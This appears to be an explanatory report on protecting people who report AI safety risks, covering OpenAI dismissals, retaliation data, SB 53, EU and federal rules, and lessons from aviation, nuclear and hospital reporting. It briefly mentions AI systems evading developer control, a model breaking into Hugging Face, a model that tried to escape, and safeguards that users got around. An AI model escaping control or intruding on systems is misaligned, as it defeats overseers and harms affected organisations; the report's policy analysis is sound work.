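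If OpenAI told its staff exactly which act led to each dismissal, they could avoid those acts and carry on with everything else. Without that information, a cautious employee will avoid anything that resembles what the three were doing, including conversations the company wants to happen. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They also asked it to keep its promise to embed outside auditors and to preserve its ability to monitor its models. According to the memo, OpenAI agrees with these recommendations.

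### Earlier disputes at OpenAI

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance, refused to sign, although his shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Chief executive Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and the company soon released former employees from the promise.

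Altman's statement may well be true, but a threat can silence people without being carried out. A former employee who kept quiet to keep their shares suffered no retaliation, so a count of retaliation would leave them out.

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat reprinted. They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that block criticism about risks, and to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked for protection for people who go public after other channels have failed. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

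Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the signatories for offering few details. The criticism is fair, because readers could not judge risks that nobody described, but the signatories' main point was that confidentiality agreements prevented them from describing those risks. Someone who breaks such an agreement to give more detail also gives the company a legitimate reason to dismiss them.

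Leopold Aschenbrenner's case resembles the dismissals of 2026. He worked on OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which the company had promised 20% of its computing power, and lost his job in April 2024. Fortune (2024) wrote that OpenAI had reportedly fired him for leaking information. By his own account, he had shared a brainstorming document about safety with outside researchers months earlier, after removing anything sensitive. He had also sent board members a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets.

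In *OpenAI #8*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz relays Aschenbrenner's claim that OpenAI told him he would have got only a warning if he had not written the memo. Mowshowitz had seen no denial when he wrote this. The following month, OpenAI told the New York Times that the security concerns Aschenbrenner raised had not led to his departure.

If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, both explanations were partly true, since the company accused him of leaking a document and punished him more severely because of a memo about a safety risk. That possibility makes statements such as "we do not fire people for raising concerns" hard to evaluate, because a company can sincerely believe them and still be less forgiving towards people who have raised concerns.

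### Shane Jones at Microsoft

Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, kept his job after going public about a flaw in an AI image generator. In December 2023 he found a way around the safeguards on DALL-E 3, which OpenAI had built and Microsoft also used. He told Microsoft, which referred him to OpenAI. When he heard nothing back, he posted an open letter on LinkedIn. He says Microsoft's lawyers told him to take it down, which he did.

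In March 2024 he wrote to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency. He warned that Copilot Designer, Microsoft's image tool, produced violent and sexual images even when users hadn't asked for them. Within days, CNBC reported that Microsoft had started blocking some of the prompts he had tested.

Jones had some advantages that a tester with an ordinary finding lacks. Anyone could check his claim by typing a few words into a public product, so he didn't need to reveal a secret to prove it. A partial fix was also easy, because blocking a prompt takes far less work than retraining a model. If he had found the same flaw three weeks before a launch, in a model that nobody outside the company could use, he would have had much less leverage.

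### Twenty-two cases

The AI Whistleblower Initiative, or AIWI, which supports people who raise concerns at AI companies, has published the largest collection of such cases. It covers six people or groups whose names are known and 16 anonymous cases from March 2025 to February 2026. The outcomes of the six named cases vary a good deal. (The column on what happened to each person draws partly on news reports.)

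| Person and company | Concern | What changed, according to AIWI | What happened to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack Poulson, Google (2018) | A censored search engine for China | Google ended the project | Resigned in protest |
| Timnit Gebru, Google (2020) | Risks of large language models | Internal policies and structure | Says Google fired her; Google said she resigned |
| Frances Haugen, Meta (2021) | Harm from social media algorithms | Influenced EU and UK laws | Left, then went public |
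| Lukasz Krupski, Tesla (from 2021) | Safety of self-driving features | Recall of 2 million vehicles | Says Tesla fired him for complaining; won two legal cases |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI (2024) | Secrecy about AI risks | Influenced California's frontier AI law | Resigned, then went public |
| Shane Jones, Microsoft (2024) | Harmful images | Changes to the product | Still at Microsoft in March 2026 |

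Only Gebru and Krupski say their employers forced them out. Jones stayed, and the other three chose to leave, although people can resign because they expect to be ignored or punished. AIWI notes that many people in its collection went on to found nonprofits or kept working in the field.

AIWI also reports that all the named cases had some effect on the company, but it counts public scrutiny as an effect, and any story that becomes public brings some scrutiny. Its evidence that particular concerns caused particular changes is uneven. Microsoft changed its product soon after Jones complained about it, so the connection is fairly clear. But the US road safety regulator had opened an investigation into Tesla's driver assistance system in 2021, well before Krupski's leak became public, so the recall might have happened without him.

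The anonymous cases are less encouraging. Members of xAI's safety team raised concerns internally about exposure to child sexual abuse material, and AIWI says that xAI did not act on them. In another case, OpenAI built a custom tool that used internal Slack messages and emails to identify which employees had access to leaked information. Any company with valuable secrets might want such a tool, but a tester who knows about it will probably be more nervous about contacting anyone outside the company.

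Six of the 16 anonymous cases concern OpenAI and five concern xAI. This doesn't necessarily mean those companies treat people worse. OpenAI gets more press attention than most of its rivals. A company whose staff are willing to talk will also produce more cases, just as the hospital units where nurses spoke openly recorded more medication errors.

AIWI based its collection on public information and asked the whistleblowers to review their own case studies, but it did not contact the companies. The collection is therefore a good guide to what can happen to people who speak up, but it can't show how often each outcome occurs.

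### Reporting a finding and resigning in protest

The collection combines two kinds of action with different aims. Jones wanted Microsoft to fix a specific flaw, while Poulson objected to a whole project and resigned. Jacob Coxon, who resigned in public protest in September 2026, acted more like Poulson.

When someone reports a specific flaw, the company can fix it and someone else can check that the fix works. The two OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring could have had what they wanted within weeks. A person who resigns in protest is usually objecting to the company's direction or its leaders' priorities, which an engineer can't fix. Outsiders also have less to check, because the evidence is a judgement the person formed over months or years.

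Resigning makes a warning more credible, because someone who gives up a well-paid job probably means what they say, whereas a tester who reports a flaw might just want credit. But an employee can resign only once, and then loses access to the systems where they might have found the next flaw. The company also loses someone who was willing to speak up, so its remaining staff may be less willing to do so on average.

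A protest resignation is therefore weak evidence about how a company treats ordinary findings. Someone who thinks a company shouldn't be building such powerful models may resign even if it fixes every reported bug. A resignation is stronger evidence if the person can describe particular findings that the company refused to act on. Korbak, Balesni and Wang don't fit either category neatly, because they did not choose to leave and the dispute is about how they shared information rather than whether a particular finding was correct.

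### How common is retaliation?

Studies of other workplaces give very different rates of retaliation, mainly because they count different people.

The highest well-known figure comes from corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than auditors or the financial regulator did. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, quit under duress or had their responsibilities changed significantly.

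That figure doesn't mean that an engineer who reports a flaw has an 82% chance of being treated the same way. The employees in the study had exposed suspected crimes, often by senior executives, at companies that stood to lose enormous sums. The study also relied on the employees' own accounts of how their employers had treated them. In some cases, losing a job may have led the person to go public, since they then had less to lose.

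Surveys reach people whose reports never made the news. One of the largest is the *Global Business Ethics Survey*, run by the US nonprofit Ethics & Compliance Initiative. It found that 79% of US employees who had reported misconduct in 2020 said they had experienced retaliation, up from 44% in 2017. Treatment of employees rarely gets so much worse in three years. Employers may have become harsher during the pandemic, but the figure probably also depends on who answers and what they count as retaliation. For example, someone who gets a dull assignment after making a report can't easily know whether the report was the reason.

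The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which protects federal employees from unfair treatment, found a lower rate in *Blowing the Whistle* (2011). About a third of federal employees who thought others had identified them as the source of a report said they had experienced threats or reprisals, roughly the same as in 1992. These employees had stronger job security than most people at AI companies, and the figure leaves out anyone whose report stayed anonymous.

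All these studies are about misconduct, such as fraud, theft or harassment. A tester who finds that a model can help with a cyberattack usually isn't accusing anyone of wrongdoing, so the rate of retaliation for safety findings may well be lower. There is no good estimate for AI companies. On this evidence, retaliation seems common enough for a tester to take seriously, but most routine findings probably don't provoke it.

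### Who is missing from the record

A collection of whistleblower cases would not normally include the evaluators whose results led OpenAI to slow down Astra, because the company acted on what they reported. Thousands of smaller findings at AI companies must end similarly, with an engineer fixing the flaw and nobody writing about it. Such collections also leave out people who find a risk and say nothing.

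In this invented example, 1,000 people each find a serious risk. Six hundred report it, and their employers punish 60 of them. The other 400 stay silent. People who were punished are much more likely to go public.

| | People | Cases that become public |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the risk, not punished | 540 | 2 |
| Reported the risk, punished | 60 | 10 |
| Stayed silent | 400 | 0 |

A newspaper reader would see 12 cases, 10 of them with retaliation, and might conclude that employers punish 83% of people who report risks. The true rate is 10%, so the public record makes retaliation look about eight times as common as it was.

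The 10% figure is also misleading because many of those who stayed silent had good reason to fear punishment. They may have worked for a vindictive manager or found a flaw in an important executive's favourite product. If employers would have punished 40% of the silent group (160 people) for reporting, the punishment rate would have been 22% had all 1,000 people reported. A survey of only those who reported would miss this, even if everyone answered honestly.

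These two biases work in opposite directions, and nobody outside a company can tell how large either is. A company whose staff are afraid to raise risks can even have a lower rate of retaliation than one whose staff speak freely, because only people who know they are safe still report risks. A lack of retaliation complaints may therefore mean either that a company's managers are very good or that its staff keep quiet.

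An AI company could use its records of who submitted each finding to compare those people's later ratings, pay and promotions with those of similar colleagues who submitted none. This comparison would pick up penalties that never lead to a complaint. The company could also ask all its technical staff, anonymously, whether they had noticed a serious risk in the past year and not reported it, which would give some idea of how many risks go unreported.

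## Protecting people who report: laws, company policies and no-blame systems

A company whose survey shows that staff are keeping quiet about risks can try to make reporting safer. In the reporting rule, this means lowering *c*, what the finder personally loses by reporting.

Protection has to cover the people who find risks, including contractors, and the kinds of risk they find, including dangers that break no law. It should hide the finder's identity where possible, so that a sponsor doesn't know whom to punish. It also has to forbid retaliation and give people a realistic way to prove it happened. A gap in any of these can make the rest useless. For example, a strict ban on retaliation doesn't help a contractor if it applies only to employees.

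Anonymity protects people less in a small team. If only five people know how to run the attack that a report describes, the sponsor has five suspects and may remember which of them complained last time. Retaliation can also be too mild for the law to cover. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) quotes an employee who expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation".

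### Dangers that break no law

In the United States, whistleblower laws mostly protect private-sector employees who report that their employer has broken a law. Many of the dangers that AI testers find break no law, or it is unclear whether they do. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a routine safety test shows that users can trick a company's new model into planning and carrying out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure to keep up with its rivals, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, and misrepresents the test results in public.

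Before California passed its frontier AI law, Bullock and Arnold wrote that it was highly uncertain whether the company had done anything illegal. An employee fired for reporting the results in confidence to a government agency might have had no legal remedy.

Some workers already have broader protection. Federal law protects federal employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, and New York similarly protects private employees. In 44 states, employers may not fire someone for disclosing information in the public interest, but Wilson and colleagues note that courts have required the employee to identify a specific law that the employer broke.

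### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, goes further for some AI employees. It protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a "catastrophic risk", even if the company has broken no law.

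The law defines this term narrowly. The risk must be that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
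- evade the control of its developer or user.

This part of the law protects a covered employee who reports to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a boss, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. It does not cover reports to journalists or outside evaluators, so a researcher who discusses a danger with METR, the nonprofit at the centre of one of OpenAI's October dismissals, gets no protection from it for that conversation.

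Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an internal channel that covered employees can use anonymously. The company must give the person who made the report a monthly update on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in the report concerned. An executive can still decide not to act, but the board will probably learn about the report.

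In the earlier example, a tester found a flaw with a 5% chance of causing $2 billion of harm. SB 53 would probably protect a covered employee who reported it if the model might break into a power company on its own and wreck the company's equipment. It would not protect them if criminals had to direct the attack, or if the $2 billion was the total from thousands of separate failures. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* criticises both limits, and points out that a risk of 49 deaths also falls short of the law's threshold. A tester often can't say whether a new kind of failure would kill 5 people or 500, so the threshold may deter people who qualify for protection.

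Employees outside the covered group, and covered employees whose findings are too small to qualify, are still protected when they report violations of the law. The law requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so if a company promises to test every model for hacking ability and skips a test, any employee who reports this to the authorities is protected. But a company can narrow what its staff may safely report by promising less.

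The employee in Bullock and Arnold's example would be only partly protected. Because people would direct the cyberattacks, the danger would not count as catastrophic. Reporting the false statements might be protected, because a large developer is not allowed to mislead the public about whether it is following its framework. If the company had launched the same model and said nothing, the employee would probably have had no protection unless the launch broke the framework.

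Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies for whistleblower protection. LawAI thinks most staff whose work touches on AI safety are probably covered employees, but a court may have to decide. Contractors are not covered, although AI companies often hire them for red-teaming. An employee can use the anonymous channel if they act in good faith, but is protected from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause" to believe the report. Someone with an honest hunch could therefore use the channel correctly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53.

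LawAI also questions what the attorney general could do with a report of a danger that breaks no law, since the office has no clear mandate to intervene. Protecting people who report to an office that can't act lowers *c* without raising *q*, the chance that the report gets the risk fixed.

### European rules since August 2026

The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects far more people than SB 53 does, including contractors, shareholders, trainees, job applicants and former staff, as well as colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation for someone else's report.

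Companies with at least 50 workers need an internal reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and, within three months of acknowledging it, explain what they have done or plan to do about it. People can also go straight to a public authority. They can go to the press if the authority fails to act in time, or if they have good reason to think the danger to the public is imminent. Each country decides whether companies have to accept anonymous reports.

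The directive protects people who report breaches of the law, or conduct that defeats the law's purpose. It does not cover dangers in general, so its protection for people who report AI risks depends on what the AI Act requires. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. This duty is broad enough to make many dangers breaches of the law, which partly fills the gap, and the company in Bullock and Arnold's example would probably have broken it.

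The gap in protection is likely to be widest for research, because the AI Act largely exempts testing and development before a model goes on the market. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face, for example, was unreleased. The directive may also give little protection to someone who works in San Francisco under a Californian contract, even if the model they are worried about is sold in the EU.

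### The federal bills

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025 with bipartisan support. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law, a security weakness that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The protection would cover reports to a regulator, the attorney general, Congress or their own managers.

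The danger does not have to threaten 50 lives or come from a listed cause. In Bullock and Arnold's example, an employee could argue that safeguards are not an appropriate response if staff know them to be weak.

But the wording may not cover the most ordinary kind of report. A tester who tells the boss about a flaw on the day of finding it is reporting a danger before the company has had a chance to mishandle it. Read strictly, the bill would protect that tester only once the company had mishandled the flaw. A court might well read it more generously, but Congress could remove the doubt by protecting reports of the danger itself.

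Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, identify two further gaps, which affect evaluators hired to test frontier models and employees who report violations of state AI laws. An AI company unhappy with an outside testing firm could stop hiring it without affecting any individual's job. The gap for evaluators is becoming more important because the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

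The bill was still in committee in June 2026, with no action since its introduction (Legisletter, *S. 1792*). That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) called the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote.

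The Great American AI Act, a broad draft from the same month, also has a section on whistleblowers, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office. The first version of the FRONTIER Act, which came later, left out whistleblower protections. It let anyone report an incident to the government through a confidential channel, but an employee could have lost their job for using it.

Three larger bills were before Congress in early December: a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. According to Hashim and colleagues, their main provisions cover testing models and blocking dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so SB 53's protections should survive whichever passes.

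| | SB 53 | EU rules | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | In force | Proposed |
| Who has protection | Employees only, with wider cover for those who handle serious risks | Employees, contractors, applicants and others | Employees and independent contractors, current or former |
| Dangers that break no law | Catastrophic risks from listed causes | Only if the conduct defeats the law's purpose | Any substantial and specific danger that the employer fails to deal with |
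| What the person hears back | Monthly updates at large developers | An explanation about three months later | No requirement |
| Dangerous conduct it may miss | Attacks that people direct, smaller harms | Research before release | New flaws the company hasn't yet responded to, speculative harms |

### Proving why someone lost their job

All these rules forbid retaliation, but companies rarely say that they are retaliating. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky launch. The company said the firing had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody can prove that such a dismissal was retaliation, and that remaining staff notice this. Outsiders would find it about as hard to prove that the dismissal was not retaliation.

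SB 53 makes it easier for employees to prove that they were dismissed for reporting a risk. The employee has to show that the report was probably a contributing factor in the dismissal. The company must then show, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed the person anyway for legitimate reasons.

Suppose a court thinks there is a 60% chance that the report contributed to a dismissal, and a 65% chance that the company would have fired the person anyway. If the employee had to prove that the report made the difference, they would lose, because the chance of that is only 35%. Under SB 53 the employee wins, because the report probably contributed and 65% falls short of clear and convincing evidence, which lawyers often put at around 75%. Courts don't calculate like this, but the example shows how the law favours the employee when the evidence is mixed.

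It also shows the downside for employers. In about two out of three cases just like this one, the company would have had a sufficient reason for the dismissal and would still lose. Some managers will respond by keeping poor performers who have filed a report. This downside seems acceptable because the company holds most of the evidence and can protect itself by recording performance problems before a report arrives.

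The European directive is stricter with employers. Once someone shows that they made a report and then suffered harm at work, the law presumes retaliation and the employer has to justify what it did.

A good rule on proof helps little if the case takes years. Aviation workers who suffer retaliation have 90 days to complain to the Department of Labor's Occupational Safety and Health Administration. Wilson and colleagues report that the investigation of a complaint by John Barnett, who had raised safety concerns at Boeing, took nearly four years. Barnett did not give evidence until three years after that, and he died by suicide during the days of questioning. Grassley's bill uses the aviation law's rules on proof but lets the employee go to a federal court if the Department of Labor has not decided within 180 days. SB 53 allows a judge to grant temporary relief while the case continues, and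 requires the judge to consider whether the dismissal would frighten other employees into silence.

Penalties are a weaker part of these protections. California can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliating, according to LawAI. In the earlier example, fixing the flaw would leave the sponsor's unit $33 million worse off, so a $10,000 fine would hardly affect its decision. The employee can also sue for damages, which could be much larger than the fine. Under Grassley's bill, an employee who won their case would get their job back and twice the pay they had lost.

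### The employer's interest in secrecy

AI companies have good reasons to control what their staff disclose. A rival could copy a training method, and a criminal could use a detailed description of how to defeat a model's safeguards. A law that protected every disclosure would also protect someone who took secrets to a competitor and called it a warning. OpenAI defended the October dismissals by alleging a "breach of trust", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). That phrase could describe a serious leak or a useful conversation about safety, depending on the facts.

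Wilson and colleagues think the conflict is smaller than companies suggest. Test results often aren't trade secrets, even when the testing method may be. A tester can tell the attorney general that attacks succeed one time in eight without disclosing the attack. But officials may need the attack to check the claim, so the most convincing reports are also the most sensitive.

Limiting who receives a report helps protect trade secrets and security. US trade secret law protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to a lawyer or government official, but only to report a suspected violation of law, so it doesn't clearly cover a danger that breaks no law. SB 53 keeps employees' reports out of public records and directs officials to consider trade secrets and security before passing reports on. Grassley's bill protects disclosures to the government and within the company, but not to the press.

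Staff who share a finding with outside evaluators are harder to protect. Evaluators often understand the finding better than a government official would, but the laws treat telling them much like telling any other outsider. The researchers OpenAI dismissed have asked the company for clear rules on this. A written list of what staff may share with each evaluator, and who can approve exceptions, would also make it easier for a company to prove a real breach.

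### What AI companies promise

OpenAI (2026) announced a revised Raising Concerns Policy on 12 January. The policy forbids retaliation against employees who raise concerns about AI safety, the law or company policy, and confirms their right to go to government agencies. Employees can report concerns to a manager, human resources, the compliance team or the legal team, or through an anonymous "Integrity Line" that is open at all hours.

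OpenAI's compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, and some matters may go to the board's audit committee. These groups are well placed to investigate harassment or fraud, but less suited to a report that a model's safeguards fail one time in eight, because they can't judge the test and don't control the engineers who would fix the flaw. Legal and security teams also have duties that may conflict with handling such a report, such as limiting the company's legal liability and tracing leaks.

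AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* raises similar doubts. It says it is unclear how far investigators are separated from OpenAI's lawyers, human resources staff and executives. It also warns that the ban on retaliation may be voluntary rather than legally binding, and that OpenAI gives no assurance that it won't use legal privilege to keep an investigation out of court.

Still, in January 2026 OpenAI was the only major AI company to have released its full whistleblowing policy, according to AIWI. Anthropic had shared some details and promised to publish the rest. AIWI also cites the AI Safety Index, in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, scored companies on whether confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements could stop staff from reporting safety concerns. Anthropic got 10 out of 10 for stating explicitly that they could not. OpenAI and Google each scored 7. Meta,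 xAI and three Chinese developers scored 0 because they had disclosed no such protection. The scores measure what companies publish, so a company with a good private policy could score badly.

Anthropic's approach suits technical findings better, at least on paper. Under the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, staff could anonymously report breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive responsible for making sure the company follows it. Reports about that officer could go to the board. The officer is better placed than a human resources team to understand a failed safeguard, but the route covered only breaches of the policy, not every safety risk. xAI, as described earlier, promises to protect people who report but names nobody to act on their reports.

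OpenAI's announcement includes no budget for acting on a report and no deadline for a fix. The monthly update required by SB 53 is the closest thing to a deadline, but a company can meet that requirement by writing each month that it is still considering the matter.

### How pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to pass the warning to TWA.

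The US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, exists to spread such warnings. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for it, but NASA runs it. Pilots were unlikely to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, whereas NASA has no power to punish them. A report goes through these steps:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends NASA an account of what happened, with their name and contact details on a separate strip. To qualify for immunity, they must file within 10 days of the event, or of learning that they may have broken a rule.
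2. Expert analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, screen it within a few working days. Accidents and crimes fall outside the system, and NASA passes those reports to the authorities with the names still attached.
3. If a report describes a hazard that needs prompt attention, NASA sends an alert to whoever can deal with it, such as the FAA, an airport or a manufacturer. Serious hazards get an "alert bulletin", and lesser ones a "for your information" notice.
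4. An analyst may phone the person to ask for more detail.
5. NASA returns the strip with a date stamp, which is the person's proof of filing. It then removes names, employers and other identifying details from the report.
6. The remaining text can go into a public database and a monthly newsletter, where other crews can learn from it.

The immunity is limited. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence. This applies only if the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the pilot was unqualified. The FAA must also not have found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years. Pilots can file as many reports as they like in that time.

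NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed the identity of anyone who filed one. It can send an alert but can't order a fix, so someone else has to decide to act.

Immunity is less useful to an AI tester than to a pilot, because the tester is usually reporting someone else's flaw and the threat comes from an employer, not a regulator. It would be more useful to an engineer who forgot to cut off a test model's internet access and who may be the only person who knows about the mistake.

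AI companies could more easily copy the practices of sending reports to an independent recipient and removing names from them. A system shared by several companies would make individual reports harder to trace and let one company learn from another's near miss. It would have to remove more than names, because a detailed account of an unreleased model might identify the company and the team. With a few hundred reports a year instead of aviation's roughly 100,000, the people who report would also be easier to identify.

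### Just culture

The exclusions in the aviation system reflect an idea called just culture. If a workplace punishes every mistake, staff will report few of them, but it still needs a way to discipline someone who knowingly endangers others. European aviation law defines a just culture as one that does not punish staff for actions in keeping with their experience and training, but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

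David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, set out a widely used version for hospitals in 2001. It distinguishes honest error from risky habits and from recklessness:

| Conduct | Example at an AI company | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | An engineer mistypes a setting and leaves a test model connected to the internet | Support the engineer and make the mistake harder to repeat |
| At-risk behaviour | An engineer skips a slow check, as the whole team does before a deadline | Coach the engineer and remove the reason for skipping it |
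| Reckless behaviour | An engineer turns off monitoring, knowing that the model has tried to escape before | Discipline the engineer |

This classification does not depend on the outcome. A mistyped setting is an honest error whether or not the model then breaks into another company. The experiments on near misses suggest that people find this hard to accept.

The psychologist James Reason recommended a "substitution test" to make such judgements fairer. Whoever is judging the case considers whether other people with the same training might have done the same thing in the same situation. If they might, punishing one person will not prevent the next mistake. The test would also help when a company accuses a researcher of sharing too much with an outside evaluator. If most colleagues in that job would have thought the disclosure was normal, the rule is unclear and the company needs to fix it.

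The safety researcher Sidney Dekker has argued that who applies the test matters more than exactly where it draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct. A sponsor whose launch has just been delayed should not decide whether the tester was reckless. Marx's scheme also does little for a tester who made no mistake but is unwelcome.

### When a regulator punishes retaliation

In most industries, an employee who suffers retaliation has to start the case and wait for it to be decided. Nuclear workers can also file a complaint, with the Department of Labor within 180 days, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, can act against the company too. Its rules forbid plant operators and their contractors to punish anyone for raising a safety concern with the NRC or their own employer. The NRC can fine a company that retaliates, or suspend or revoke its licence.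 Its rules also ban agreements that stop workers from taking safety concerns to the NRC.

The NRC used its power over restarts at the Millstone plant in Connecticut, where an engineer, George Galatis, had objected for years to how the plant handled spent fuel. By spring 1996, all three reactors had shut down because of a range of safety problems. That October, the NRC ordered the owner, Northeast Utilities, to produce a plan for dealing with employees' safety concerns and to have an independent third party oversee it before the reactors could restart. The first reactor restarted in the summer of 1998.

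Millstone's treatment of employees was only one of its problems, so the order doesn't explain the whole delay. But the order gave the executives who most wanted the reactors running a strong reason to make it safe for staff to speak up, because retaliation could now delay the restart.

No permanent law gives a US regulator similar power over AI companies. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before the release of an advanced model, and the regulator could in principle refuse approval to a company that had punished its testers. The NRC can also send inspectors to talk to staff at a plant without waiting for a formal complaint. An AI regulator would need the same access to notice that a safety team had stopped raising concerns.

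### Does protection increase reporting?

Danish air traffic controllers used to file about 15 safety reports a year, because they could face punishment for what they described. In 2001 parliament made reports confidential and protected people from punishment for mistakes they reported. Controllers filed more than 900 reports in the first year of the new system.

The increase can't be attributed to protection alone, because the law also made reporting compulsory and punished people who failed to report, while the air traffic control company encouraged its staff to use the system. Still, a rise of about sixtyfold suggests that controllers had known about far more problems than they had reported.

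Ordinary employment law has a weaker record. The 2002 Sarbanes-Oxley Act strengthened job protection for people who report fraud at listed US companies. The study of corporate fraud by Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that the share exposed by employees did not rise afterwards, but few of the cases came after the law, so this is only suggestive. It also found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries. People who report fraud against government health programmes can often claim part of the money the government recovers, so the difference suggests that partly protecting people who report may do less than rewarding them.

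Differences between the two systems help explain the two results. The Danish system ruled out punishment in advance and asked controllers to report routine errors. Sarbanes-Oxley let employees bring a legal case after they lost their jobs for accusing their bosses of a crime. Most findings at AI companies are more like the Danish reports, which is a reason to put more effort into safe, routine reporting channels than into remedies for people who have lost their jobs.

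Protection that is easy to obtain can make reports less reliable. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) describes a laboratory experiment in which employees could report an employer's misconduct to a prosecutor. When employees only had to believe that misconduct had happened to qualify for protection, both truthful and fraudulent reports increased. Prosecutors then had less reason to investigate, which weakened the deterrent effect on employers. Stricter rules that based protection on the facts rather than on belief reduced these problems.

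SB 53 and Grassley's bill both use a standard of reasonable belief, so the same could happen under them. But false reports should do less damage at AI companies, because an engineer can often rerun a test, while the prosecutors in the experiment had to decide whom to believe. Stricter conditions for protection would also discourage honest testers who are unsure, as strict checks on rewards do.

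## Giving every finding an owner, a deadline and a verified fix

Even if a company protects its staff, they will report few risks if nobody acts on their reports. Much of the evidence for this comes from hospitals, which ask nurses and doctors to report errors and near misses. Researchers have often asked these staff why they don't report them.

### Reports that nobody answers

In *Policy implementers’ perspectives of the implementation of the national guidelines*, a doctor at a South African public hospital complained that "all we do is just fill in the form", because junior doctors rarely heard what happened next. A nurse at another hospital saw no point in reporting without feedback. In *Medication Errors in Secondary Care Hospitals in Kuwait*, 77.4% of health professionals had filed no incident report in the previous 12 months. Lack of feedback discouraged 31.3% of them, and about as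 many disliked the long and complicated forms.

A reply doesn't help much if no action follows. Some staff in *Beyond the report*, a study of maternity services, were frustrated by stock answers such as "we are recruiting". One midwife had often filled in the recommendations box but couldn't recall ever getting a response. Staff were more willing to report when they could see reports having an effect. In the reporting rule, feedback raises *q*, the chance that a report gets the risk fixed, only if there is progress to share.

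In some places, fear is a bigger barrier to reporting than futility. *Development of a theoretical framework of factors affecting patient safety incident reporting* reviewed 110 articles and found 748 mentions of barriers to reporting. Fear of adverse consequences was the most common, with 161 mentions. That count partly reflects what researchers chose to ask about, but a survey of 308 Jordanian nurses, *Awareness of reporting practices and barriers to incident reporting among nurses*, also found that the main barriers were worry about discipline, fear of blame and forgetting. So hospital staff who report risks probably need protection as well as a response, as the finder in the earlier example did.

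All these studies rely on the reasons people give. A 2007 trial in South Australia by Evans and colleagues provides better evidence because it compared two groups of ten hospital units. One group received training, easier ways to report and more feedback, and the other did not. Reporting rose in the first group. The trial can't show how much of the increase came from the feedback, since the units got everything at once.

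### How a nuclear plant handles a reported problem

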